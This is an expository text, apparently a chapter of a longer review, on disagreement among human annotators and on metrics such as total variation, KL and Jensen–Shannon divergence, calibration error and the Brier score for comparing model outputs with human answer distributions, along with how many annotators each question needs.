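People may also differ in how they approach a whole task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such differences among VariErr's four annotators. Of the four, one chose "neutral" most often and "follows" least often, and another chose "contradicts" most often. Agreement between any two annotators was only 0.31 to 0.41, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

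The researchers then tested whether a program could tell which annotator had written a given label and explanation. A language model turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Because two explanations of the same item naturally resemble each other, the researchers removed the part of the vector that pointed in the same direction as the item itself:

r = e − (e · q)q

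Here e is the vector for the label and explanation, q is the vector for the item, and both have length 1. The remainder r should depend less on the subject matter and more on the person. The program was trained on 250 items and tested on the other 250.

It identified the right person from a single annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Chen, Hong and colleagues averaged 50 annotations by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. Averaging helps because the 50 items have different subjects, whose effects tend to cancel out, while the person's habits stay the same.

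Much of what the program recognised may be writing style. The annotators differed in how long their explanations were and how often they used words such as "might" or wrote in the first person. Someone can have a distinctive style and still agree with everyone else about what a sentence means. The annotators also differed in how often they chose each label, which is more relevant to scoring because a person who regularly prefers "neutral" will shift the vote shares on many items.

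Such a preference is still a weak explanation for any one answer. Splitting the error term of the earlier rating formula in two gives

rating = overall average + question effect + person's general habit + person's view of this question + slip on this occasion

A survey that asks each person many questions, each only once, can estimate the first three terms. It can't separate the last two, because a person's unusual answer to one question might be a considered view or a slip. Only a second answer to the same question can separate them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, uses VariErr for this reason. It treats VariErr's second round of judgments as a way to assess how consistent annotators are with themselves as well as with each other.

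With four annotators, neither study can show how common particular habits are among people in general.

### Adding context

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people agree more when they have more information. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each, for example "boating" with "picnicking". They then asked different raters whether the changed version followed from the original, showing them just the two words, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph and the changed sentence.

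People disagreed more when they were shown more text. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, when shown only the words, most people thought boating might or might not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, the larger group thought the sentence about picnicking contradicted it, while a smaller group remained neutral.

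Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people who see a single word rely on its conventional meaning, whereas a paragraph gives them more to interpret in their own way. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that long texts tire raters, and tired raters give more scattered answers. But fatigue should not sort people into distinct clusters, and the evidence for separate clusters was about twice as strong for sentences as for words. That evidence did not increase significantly from sentences to paragraphs, so the further rise in variance from sentences to paragraphs could be mostly fatigue.

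These paragraphs were the text surrounding each sentence, and nobody had chosen them to answer the question that divided the raters. Information can settle a disagreement when it supplies the specific missing fact, such as the number of cycles in the engineering question discussed earlier. Ying and colleagues recommend that researchers withhold or supply particular facts and see how the answers of people and models change. For the remark about "discussing her art", researchers would show some participants the preceding message. If those participants then agreed that the remark was unsupportive, the key would be right for the full conversation but wrong as a guide to the isolated sentence.

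### Telling the causes apart

The studies suggest a different test for each main cause of disagreement.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ask the same person again after a delay, or show them their earlier explanation | They change their answer or reject the explanation |
| Unclear wording | Rewrite the question or options without changing the situation | A new group agrees much more than the first |
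| Ambiguous evidence | Supply the missing fact, in different versions for different groups | People in each group converge, and the answer depends on the fact supplied |
| Lasting personal difference | Repeat the question after a delay, with clear wording and the same facts, and ask for reasons | Each person keeps their answer and still accepts their reasons |

Checking the wording first makes sense because an unclear question can produce the same response patterns as any other cause of disagreement. A person may change their answer to the Xiao Guang question because none of the options fits, or may settle on one interpretation of the faulty options and give the same answer for months.

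Ambiguous evidence and personal difference are easy to confuse, since people can fill the same gap in the same way every time. In the example of Kofi's torn net, researchers could tell one group that he will inspect the net before setting out and another that he will not. In the second group, people who chose the repair equipment because they expected him to notice the tear should switch to fishing. If any still choose the equipment, the researchers can ask them what Kofi knows about the net. Those who then realise that he is unaware of the damage had made a slip, while those who insist that he must know have misunderstood the story, even if they answer consistently.

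We can make that last judgment because the story states what Kofi saw. In another question from Ying and colleagues' study, participants judged whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue and kill a doctor crossing the road, or swerve and kill the homeless person inside it. According to the answer key, the car should not continue, but participants were quite uncertain. No fact in the story makes either choice a mistake. If someone asked again weeks later still thinks the car should continue, and still accepts their earlier reasons, the best explanation is that they disagree with whoever wrote the key.

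## How to measure the distance between a model and people

Once researchers decide that the target should include a disagreement among people, they need a score that compares the probability a model gives each option with the share of people who chose it. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same models differently.

Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% across the three options of a question, written (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Model A is certain of the first option, so its answer is (1, 0, 0). Model B answers (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and model C answers (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). If the answer key is the most popular option, A and B are right and C is wrong.

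### Total variation distance

The simplest measure adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halves the total:

TVD = ½ × sum over options of |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who chose option k, and qₖ is the model's probability for it. Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0 to 1. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Model A gives no probability to the options that 40% of people chose, so 0.4 would have to move from the first option to the others. The distance is 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C, which gives the second option too much probability. C is therefore closer to people than A, even though A is right and C is wrong when scored by accuracy.

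C could still be the worse guide for someone who has to act on one answer, because its top choice agrees with only 30% of people, while A's choice agrees with 60%. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* raises the general objection that scores against distributions measure how well a model matches the shares of people who chose each answer, not whether it makes good decisions.

Models also rank differently by accuracy and by distance in real tests. Riedler and colleagues asked 13 models whether a sentence follows from a photograph. Molmo2-8B agreed with the human majority most often, at 61.8% compared with 58.5% for InternVL3.5-8B. But InternVL3.5-8B was closest to the distribution of human answers, with a distance of 0.388 compared with 0.401 for Molmo2-8B. With only five annotators per item, the difference in distance is too small to say much about which model is closer.

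### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio between the shares instead of the gap:

KL(people to model) = sum over options of pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the share of people who chose each answer and the probability the model gave it, then averages these logarithms over people's answers. For model B, it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.02. For C, it is 0.09. For A, it is infinite, because A gave zero probability to options that some people chose. One such item makes the average over a whole benchmark infinite, even if only one person in a thousand chose the option that the model ruled out.

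Researchers can avoid infinite values by adding a small constant to every probability and rescaling. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) does this with a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ for a related measure. But the constant then largely determines the score. Model A's divergence would be 8.3 with 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.9 with 0.001.

Very small probabilities cause the same trouble. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score language models by KL divergence but use only the five most probable tokens, partly because OpenAI's interface returns no more. They consider the probabilities of the other tokens, often below 0.000001, negligible. A probability that small hardly affects total variation distance, but if 10% of people chose that option, it would add 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001), or 1.15, to the KL divergence, about fifty times model B's whole score.

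KL also depends on the direction of the comparison. From model A to people it is only ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, because it averages over the model's answers and A never gives the other two. Pavlovic and colleagues, like Chen, Zhang and colleagues, measure from people to the model, which penalises a model for leaving out answers that people gave.

Cross-entropy, a common training objective, equals this KL divergence plus a term that measures how divided people are. A model that matched a human distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) exactly would have a cross-entropy of 0.90, while a perfect prediction on a unanimous item would have 0. Averages from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, because the benchmark with more disagreement has a higher minimum. Leonardelli and colleagues used cross-entropy in the 2023 LeWiDi competition but dropped it in 2025, citing research that found it had several counterintuitive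 properties. For unordered options, they switched to the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance when each person chooses one option.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JS = ½ × KL(people to m) + ½ × KL(model to m)

JS divergence measures how much information one answer gives, on average, about whether it came from people or the model, when both sources are equally likely. It is zero when people and the model have the same distribution of answers. It reaches its maximum when they never choose the same option, because any answer then identifies its source. Swapping people and the model doesn't change the result.

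The maximum Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Many researchers also take the square root of the divergence and call the result the JS distance, as Nie and colleagues did for ChaosNLI. The same disagreement between Model A and people could thus be reported as 0.16, 0.24, 0.40 or 0.49. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses natural-log divergence, base-2 divergence and distance in different tables, but states which one each table uses. Wu and colleagues call their measure for multiple-choice questions a divergence in the main text of the CogGym paper and a distance in an appendix, so readers can't be sure how to compare its scores with those in other papers.

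Taking the square root makes the measure a metric. In a metric, as defined in *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017), the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. So if two groups of people are 0.05 apart, a model's distances from them can differ by at most 0.05.

The table gives the results for the three models. The last row uses a measure for ordered options, described later, on the assumption that the three options form a scale.

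| Measure | Model A (1, 0, 0) | Model B (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | Model C (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right | right | wrong |
| Total variation distance | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| KL divergence, people to model | infinite | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| JS divergence, base 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| JS distance, base 2 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Earth mover's distance, normalised | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

All the distances put B first and A last here, but they can disagree when a model ignores a small minority. The total variation distance is 0.1 both when people split 90–10 and the model is certain of the majority's answer, and when people split 50–50 and the model says 60–40. The base-2 JS divergence is 0.052 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves upper and lower limits on JS divergence for a given total variation distance. Someone who wants to penalise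 models for erasing minority answers has a reason to prefer JS. Its drawback is that 0.052 has no simple meaning, whereas a total variation distance of 0.1 means that ten percentage points of probability would have to move for the model to match people.

### Answers on a scale

Measures such as total variation distance ignore the order of the options. If everyone puts a slider at 70, a model that answers 71 has a total variation distance of 1 from people, the same as a model that answers 0.

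Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, counts how far the probability has to move as well as how much of it. The name comes from treating one distribution as piles of earth that someone has to shovel into the shape of the other. For options at equal steps along a scale,

EMD = sum over steps of |Pₖ − Qₖ|

where Pₖ is the share of people who answered k or lower, and Qₖ is the model's probability of doing so. Dividing by the length of the scale gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. The model that answers 71 then scores 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model that answers 0 scores 0.70.

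Leonardelli and colleagues used this measure for sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6 and paraphrase ratings from −5 to 5. They measured each move by the number of points it covers, so going from 1 to 2 on the sarcasm scale counts the same as going from 5 to 6. People may not see these steps as equal. If the options have no natural order, as with Robin being in a car or on a plane, the result would depend on the order in which someone listed them.

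### Matching the average or the whole spread

Suppose half the people answer 0 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other half answer 100. A model that always outputs 50 matches their mean, although nobody gave that answer. Its normalised earth mover's distance from the human distribution is 0.5, because all of its probability has to move half the length of the scale to match the human answers.

In the LeWiDi paraphrase data, four annotators rated how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases, giving scores of −3, −1, 4 and 5. A model that always answered 1 would be close to the mean of 1.25, but its normalised earth mover's distance from their ratings would be 0.33. Its answer would represent neither the two annotators who leaned towards calling the questions different nor the two who thought them close paraphrases.

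Earth mover's distance can also miss differences between models. When half of people answer 0 and half answer 100, it gives 0.5 to any model that always gives the same answer, whatever that answer is. Total variation distance gives 0.5 to a model that always answers 0, because it agrees with half the people, and 1 to a model that always answers 50. Plotting the answers would show the difference even more clearly.

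Many comparisons between models and people use only means. For each CogGym experiment, Wu and colleagues pair the mean human response to every item with the model's mean, then compute the squared correlation, R². This shows whether the model's answers rise and fall with people's across items, such as whether a model blames someone more in the situations where people do.

A high correlation doesn't require the means to be equal. If people's means on three questions are 20, 50 and 80 and a model's are 45, 50 and 55, R² is a perfect 1, although the model's means all lie within 5 points of the midpoint. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model with means of 80, 50 and 20 would also get an R² of 1. Reporting the unsquared correlation would reveal the reversed order, and reporting the average absolute difference between the means would show how far the model's answers are from people's.

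For multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues correlate the model's probability for each option with the share of people who chose it. They pool many items, but the same calculation on the worked example's three options gives an R² of 0.84 for model A, 0.85 for B and 0.40 for C. By this measure, A is almost level with B and far ahead of C, whereas every distance in the table ranks C ahead of A.

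Wu and colleagues therefore report a second score for the whole distribution, using earth mover's distance for sliders and the JS measure for multiple-choice questions. They also score a baseline that spreads its probability evenly over every possible answer. The baseline helps readers interpret the scores, because even an uninformed guess can score far below the maximum distance of 1. On CogGym's text experiments, the baseline scores 0.28.

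### How close people are to each other

A model's distance from a group of people means little unless readers know how far apart two groups of people would be. Researchers usually estimate this human reference by randomly splitting the participants into two halves and calculating the distance between them with the same measure used for the model. Wu and colleagues average the results of 100 random splits so that the reference does not depend on a single split.

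Each half has only half as many people as the full sample, so its means are noisier and the correlation between the halves is too low. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates what the correlation would be between two groups the size of the full sample:

r′ = 2r / (1 + r)

The formula follows from splitting the variance in the means into two parts. Let S be the variance from real differences between the questions, and E the variance from the chance selection of people in a half. If chance affects the halves independently, the correlation between them is r = S/(S + E). Doubling the number of people halves the chance variance, so the corrected correlation is S/(S + E/2), which equals 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.80, the corrected correlation is 1.60/1.80 = 0.89.

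Wu and colleagues correct the correlation before squaring it, which would give a human reference of 0.79 in this example. A model could score higher, because the reference compares two noisy groups, while a model that predicted the true population means exactly would add no noise. By the same algebra, that model's expected R² against the full group would be about 0.89. Wu and colleagues call their reference conservative.

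The Spearman–Brown formula applies only to correlations. If two halves are 0.18 apart on a divergence scale, the formula would raise that to 0.31, even though larger groups from the same population should differ less. Wu and colleagues' appendix accordingly describes the correction only for the R² reference.

Without a correction, comparing two halves of a small sample makes people look further apart than they are. Suppose a population is evenly divided between two options and researchers ask twenty people. Two random halves of ten will have an average total variation distance of 0.18 by chance. A model that answers exactly 50–50 will be 0.09 from the full group, on average. A worse model could therefore score 0.15 and seem to match people better than people match each other. CogGym's reference includes items with as few as ten answers, or about five per half.

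One remedy is to compare groups of equal size. Researchers can draw ten answers from the model and compare them with ten people's answers, so that a perfect model would also score about 0.18. Or they can recruit a second full-sized group, as Nie and colleagues did for some items with another 100 people. The number of people needed for a stable reference depends on the question, but the model's score and the human reference should always have the same amount of chance variation.

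### Why ordinary calibration fails when people disagree

Another common test checks a model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and most studies count an answer as accurate if it matches the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes ECE ill-defined on questions that divide people. If people split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on every item in a benchmark and a model reports exactly those shares, its top option always matches the majority. Its accuracy is then 100% but its confidence is only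 60%, so its ECE is 0.4. A model that is always certain of the majority option has an ECE of 0. The first model could lower its ECE only by reporting shares that are further from the human ones.

Baan and colleagues showed on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI that expected calibration error (ECE) can give a better score to a model that matches people less closely. A hypothetical model that reported the exact share of people who chose each label had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier, had a better ECE of 0.14, although its average total variation distance from people was 0.26.

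Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which changes the temperature T in the softmax formula given earlier. Raising T from 1 to 2 made RoBERTa less certain and cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but its distance from people only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but the model also matched people almost perfectly on fewer items. They chose the temperature that gave the best ECE on the test items, so ordinary use of the method would probably do no better.

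For a human reference, they used 20 randomly chosen votes per item to predict the distribution of all 100. These predictions were far closer to the full distribution than RoBERTa's, with or without temperature scaling. Because the 20 votes were part of the 100, the human predictions look slightly better than predictions from new people's votes would, but this advantage is too small to explain the gap.

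### Checking uncertainty item by item

Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model with people item by item. Their main measure, DistCE, is the total variation distance. They also propose two other measures, each for one feature of the distribution.

EntCE is the model's entropy minus people's entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −(sum over options of pₖ × ln pₖ)

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when people split evenly. In the worked example, people's entropy is 0.90 and models B and C both have 0.94, so EntCE, the difference between the model's entropy and people's, is about 0.05 for each. EntCE can't detect that C has swapped the two leading options. A model that answered (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) would get the best possible EntCE, 0, despite reversing people's order. RankCS, the share of items on which the model ranks all the options as people do, would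 detect both mistakes. But it uses only the order of the probabilities, so a nearly even (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) would count as a match.

*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) applied DistCE and EntCE to language models, alongside cross-entropy, JS divergence and Manhattan distance, because it found no definitive standard. It averaged the absolute values of EntCE. With signed values, too much certainty on some items would cancel out too little on others.

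Baan and colleagues also call DistCE a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. This is correct if researchers know the true population shares, but it can fail when they estimate the shares from a few votes. Suppose 90% of a population would choose A over B, and researchers ask five people. All five will choose A 59% of the time. The average total variation distance from the five votes is 0.10 for a model that assigns A 100% and 0.12 for a model that assigns the correct 90%, so the overconfident model scores better.

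The Brier score avoids this problem by squaring the gaps:

Brier score = sum over options of (pₖ − qₖ)²

This measure's expected value is lowest when the model's predicted shares match the true shares, however many votes there are. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it, among other measures, in a later assessment of calibration.

Tao and colleagues accept Baan and colleagues' criticism of ECE but keep a modified version. They draw a label at random in proportion to the human shares instead of using the majority label, calculate the ECE, and average it over 100 draws. A model that gives 60% probability to an option chosen by 60% of people is then right 60% of the time, so it is well calibrated. This version estimates how overconfident the model would seem to someone comparing it with one randomly chosen person at a time.

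One test compared the two versions of expected calibration error (ECE) on artificial data in which people split 70–30 on one group of examples and agreed on the rest. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the ordinary ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the modified ECE from 6.3% to 9.6%. A researcher who looked only at the ordinary ECE would have concluded that the model had improved.

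Scaling to majority labels doesn't always make calibration worse. On ChaosNLI, it cut the error of a larger RoBERTa model from 27.8% to 10.6% by the modified measure, though scaling to the human shares cut it to 3.2%.

Even the modified ECE averages over items and uses only the model's top option. Suppose people all choose the same option on half the items and split evenly between two options on the other half. A model that always gives 75% to the unanimous choice, or to one of the two tied options, has a modified ECE of 0 because people choose its top option 75% of the time on average. But it is off by 25 percentage points on every item. Tao and colleagues also report the Brier score, which would penalise all of these errors.

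*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* addresses the same weakness in its study of whether tweets contain arguments with unstated parts. It compares the model's average probability on tweets that everyone judged to contain such an argument with its average on tweets that everyone judged not to. The difference is about zero for a model that stays near the decision threshold on every tweet, even if its average calibration looks acceptable. The study also correlates the model's uncertainty with the entropy of people's answers, to test whether the model is more uncertain on the tweets that people disagree about.

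A measure can also favour models trained in a particular way. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares models trained on human shares with models trained on single labels. The first group is trained to minimise KL divergence, which is also one of the test scores, so that score can favour them. The study therefore also reports the Brier score and the correlation between model and human entropy, which none of the models were trained to optimise.

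## How many people each question needs

If 70% of a population would answer yes to a question, a small sample could easily show 50% or 90%. The usual size of this chance error, called the standard error, depends on the population share p and the number of people asked, K:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / K)

If 70% of people would choose an answer, the standard error of the estimated share is 23 percentage points with 4 people, 14 with 10 and 5 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many people. Researchers would need about 320 people to get within five percentage points of the true share in 95% of samples.

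The ambiguous stories in Ying and colleagues' revised study show that four people per question is a realistic number. When the true split is 70–30, four people will tie 26% of the time, and the less popular answer will get most of their votes 8% of the time. Even a model that predicted the true split exactly would differ from the observed shares by an average of 0.19 in total variation distance. Its score on any one question would therefore be a poor measure of the model.

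Averaging the share of yes answers over many questions reduces the error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Over 200 questions of this kind, the average share has a standard error of only 0.016. But distances are never negative, so they can't cancel out. The perfect model's average distance over the 200 questions would be about 0.19 instead of 0, and adding more questions would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 0.

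These calculations also assume that different people answer each question. If the same four people answered all 200, a habit such as preferring "yes" would affect every question, and averaging would not remove it.

### More questions or more people

A fixed budget can pay for a few answers to many questions or many answers to a few. Suppose a benchmark's makers can afford 1,000 answers to yes-or-no questions. The true share of yes answers averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from one question to the next. With N questions and K people per question,

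variance of the benchmark's average = (variance between questions + average of p(1 − p) / K) / N

| People per question | Questions | Standard error for one 70–30 question | Standard error of the benchmark's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.23 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.065 |

Adding people to an existing question reduces only the chance error on that question. Adding a new question also makes the benchmark more representative of all the questions it could have contained. For a fixed total number of responses, one person per question therefore gives the steadiest average, but almost no information about any single question.

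Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result about ranking models by accuracy. They considered two classifiers of different accuracy on questions with two options. With a fixed budget, a benchmark's makers can collect one label for each of many questions, or collect several labels for each of fewer questions and take the majority vote. If the budget is large enough, collecting one label per question gives the more accurate classifier the best chance of scoring higher. Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found the same for small budgets.

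If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the expected gap between the classifiers' scores 1.32 times as large. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many questions, with one label each, doesn't change the expected gap but divides the chance error by √3, or about 1.73, which is a bigger improvement. A majority vote of three can never make the gap more than 1.5 times as large.

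The theorem assumes that every question has a correct answer and that each independently drawn label is more likely to be right than wrong. It also assumes that label errors don't favour the worse classifier, as they could if its developer had trained it on part of the test set. New questions must be cheap compared with labels, as existing tweets are, but Social IQA's specially written stories fit this condition less well. Dorner and Hardt leave questions with three or more options as an open problem.

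Single labels are also better for ranking classifiers than for measuring their accuracy. If the labels are 80% accurate and errors are independent, a classifier that is right 90% of the time matches them only 74% of the time. Dorner and Hardt make an exception for benchmarks that need a precise accuracy figure, and agree that studying disagreement requires several labels per question.

When a model is scored on how well it predicts the split in people's answers, total variation distance can favour an overconfident model if few people answer each question. Adding more questions does not correct this. Suppose people divide 70–30 on every question, and a lower distance is better. With one human answer per question, a model that predicts the correct split has an average distance of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for a model that is certain of the majority's answer. With 100 answers per question, the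 correct model's average distance falls to about 0.04, while the overconfident model's stays at about 0.30.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the trade-off with simulations based on real ratings. They compared two simulated models, one closer to people's answers than the other, and looked for the smallest total number of answers that made the difference statistically significant. The table shows that total and the most effective number of people per question.

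| Ratings | Accuracy: total answers | Accuracy: people per question | Total variation: total answers | Total variation: people per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments (2 options) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (3 options) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures (2 options) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job-related tweets (5 options) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
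| Job-related tweets (12 options) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The figures for total variation are poor targets for a real benchmark because they leave so few questions. With 80 people per question, 500 answers cover about six questions, and with 240 people per question, 250 answers cover one. Pandita and colleagues also measured the confidence interval around the difference between the models. For total variation, that interval was narrowest with one to eight people per question on the same five sets of ratings.

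K in these simulations also counts the answers drawn from each model, so some of the benefit of a larger K may come from measuring the models better, which would not require more people. The researchers did not have the budget to test their results on newly collected data. Their study is good evidence that the best allocation depends on the measure, but weaker evidence for any particular number of people.

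*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion about graded ratings. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and with a fixed budget, it could be better to collect as many as 100. The paper's two main datasets had five ratings per item, too few to show the shape of any one item's distribution. The researchers assumed a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale, which cannot have separate peaks at, say, 30 and 70.

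These results are compatible with Dorner and Hardt's. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more questions for testing whether a model matches the majority, and more people per question for capturing the range of opinion. Both also worked on the two simulation studies.

The number of people needed per question can depend on the scoring formula. The Brier score does not reward overconfidence when few people answer, so a benchmark that only has to rank models by how closely they match the split in human answers could use it with few people per question and many questions. Such a benchmark still could not show which questions divide people.

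Finding those questions takes more answers. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* compares the entropy of answers from small groups with the entropy of all 100 answers to each question in ChaosNLI. The correlation was 0.44 for three people, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty.

The same study trained models on answers from different numbers of people and measured how much of the benefit of 100 answers remained. Training on 10 people's answers achieved 91% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 74% of the improvement in recognising contested items. The latter rose to 89% with 20 people and 98% with 50. All the tests used the full 100 answers, so the study does not show that 10 are enough to test a model. For three-option questions like these, 20 to 50 people seem reasonable for identifying contested items. Reporting the split on a particular question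 calls for about 100 people.

### What the answers cost

Passonneau and Carpenter's labels cost little more than a cent per answer. That price is over a decade old and was for choosing a word's dictionary sense, so a new benchmark of social reasoning would probably cost more. If each question takes 20 seconds and participants earn $15 an hour, collecting 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions would take about 556 hours and cost about $8,300 in pay alone. Ten answers per question would cost about $830.

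Graded ratings take longer than votes. In the image study by Collins and colleagues, giving probabilities took about 18 times as long. The format used by Ying and colleagues requires six slider movements for a three-option question, because each option has a rating slider and a confidence slider. If this increased the response time from 20 seconds to a minute, the same budget would pay for a third as many people.

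Sliders may make up for some of this because an average rating can become stable with few people. Ratings of the remark about "discussing her art" had a standard deviation of 21.6 points, so the standard error of their mean would be 6.8 points with ten people and 2.2 with 100. Ten ratings would still be too few to tell whether people formed two groups.

Researchers also have to pay for screening, such as ChaosNLI's entry test and repeated checks. If they later exclude a fifth of the answers, they need to pay for 125 to end up with 100.

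Asking more people does not correct for careless answers. If a share c of participants click at random on a question with two options, then

observed share = (1 − c)p + c/2

If 10% of people click at random, a true share of 90% would appear as 86%. Adding more people does not reduce this four-point error, which is larger than the standard error of about three points for a sample of 100.

Easy check questions catch participants who click at random, but a capable language model would pass them. If many participants pasted the benchmark questions into the same chatbot, the supposedly human distribution would shift towards that chatbot's answers. The chatbot would then look more human-like when researchers tested it on the benchmark.

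### Using models in place of people

*Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could predict the answers of 100 people after reading a few people's explanations. The researchers used 341 ChaosNLI items for which the VariErr annotators had written exactly four explanations. They gave each item to Llama 3 and Mixtral, two open-weight models, as a multiple-choice question, with or without the explanations. They then averaged each model's probabilities for the three options over every order of the options.

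Mixtral's total variation distance from the 100 people's answers was 0.342 without explanations, only slightly lower than the 0.350 for a uniform guess. Adding the four explanations and their labels reduced it to 0.232. The same addition reduced Llama 3's distance only from 0.260 to 0.245.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) then tested in *A Rose by Any Other Name* whether models could write the explanations too. They asked a model to list reasons for each label, then kept one reason for each annotator who had chosen that label. In another version, they used no human labels and gave the model one reason for each of the three options. The table shows their results for GPT-4o alongside simpler estimates for the same 341 items.

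| Estimate of the 100 people's answers | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for all three options | 0.350 |
| Labels from VariErr's four annotators | 0.296 |
| MNLI's five original votes | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.289 |
| GPT-4o with its own explanations, no human labels | 0.275 |
| GPT-4o with its own explanations, selected by human labels | 0.226 |
| GPT-4o with human explanations | 0.223 |

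GPT-4o's explanations were almost as useful as human ones when people's labels determined how many to include for each option, but most of the benefit disappeared without those labels. Llama 3 did worse with unguided explanations (0.310) than with none (0.284). The content of the explanations also mattered, because Llama 3's predictions became much worse when the researchers substituted explanations of other items with the same labels. The method can therefore save people from writing explanations, but a few people still need to answer each question.

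The models' advantage over the five original votes is exaggerated because Nie and colleagues chose items whose original votes split 3–2, and many of these were less contested than that split suggested. Comparing the models with five new people would be fairer. On a question that splits 60–30–10, the answers of five randomly chosen people would be about 0.23 away from the population's on average, close to GPT-4o's result with explanations.

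Chen, Wang and colleagues also warn that estimates with similar distances can have very different shapes. They found large differences when they plotted the distributions and when they used them to train smaller models. An estimate's average distance is therefore not enough to show that it can replace human answers.

Using many models does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues asked 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to label 1,000 items from each of ChaosNLI's three sources. They treated the models' labels as votes and compared the shares with those of 100 people. To express the result as a number of people, they used the expected squared error of m randomly drawn human votes:

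expected squared error = J / m, where J = average over questions of (1 − sum of pₖ²)

On the MNLI items, J was about 0.454 and the panel's squared error was 0.197. Dividing J by this error shows that the panel was as accurate as 2.3 human answers per question. The figure was 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI, so four randomly chosen people would be expected to beat the full panel of 32 models on every source. A different panel of 32 models was only as accurate as 1.5 people when judging whether online comments were toxic.

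Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three ChaosNLI sources. The error keeps falling towards zero as more people answer. Choosing models whose mistakes differ works better than adding similar ones. On MNLI, a selected panel of five was equivalent to about 2.5 people, slightly more than the full panel of 32, although the researchers chose and tested the five on the same items.

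This study collected only one label per item from each model and did not record the model's uncertainty. Estimates based on the models' probabilities, which the two studies with explanations used, could therefore be better.

The comparison is circular if the model standing in for people resembles the system being tested. Suppose 60% of people choose A but the stand-in estimates 80%. A related model that also gives 80% would get a distance of 0, although it is 0.20 away from people, while a model that correctly gives 60% would get a distance of 0.20. Using another developer's model as the stand-in may not prevent this, since Li and colleagues found that models from different developers share errors.

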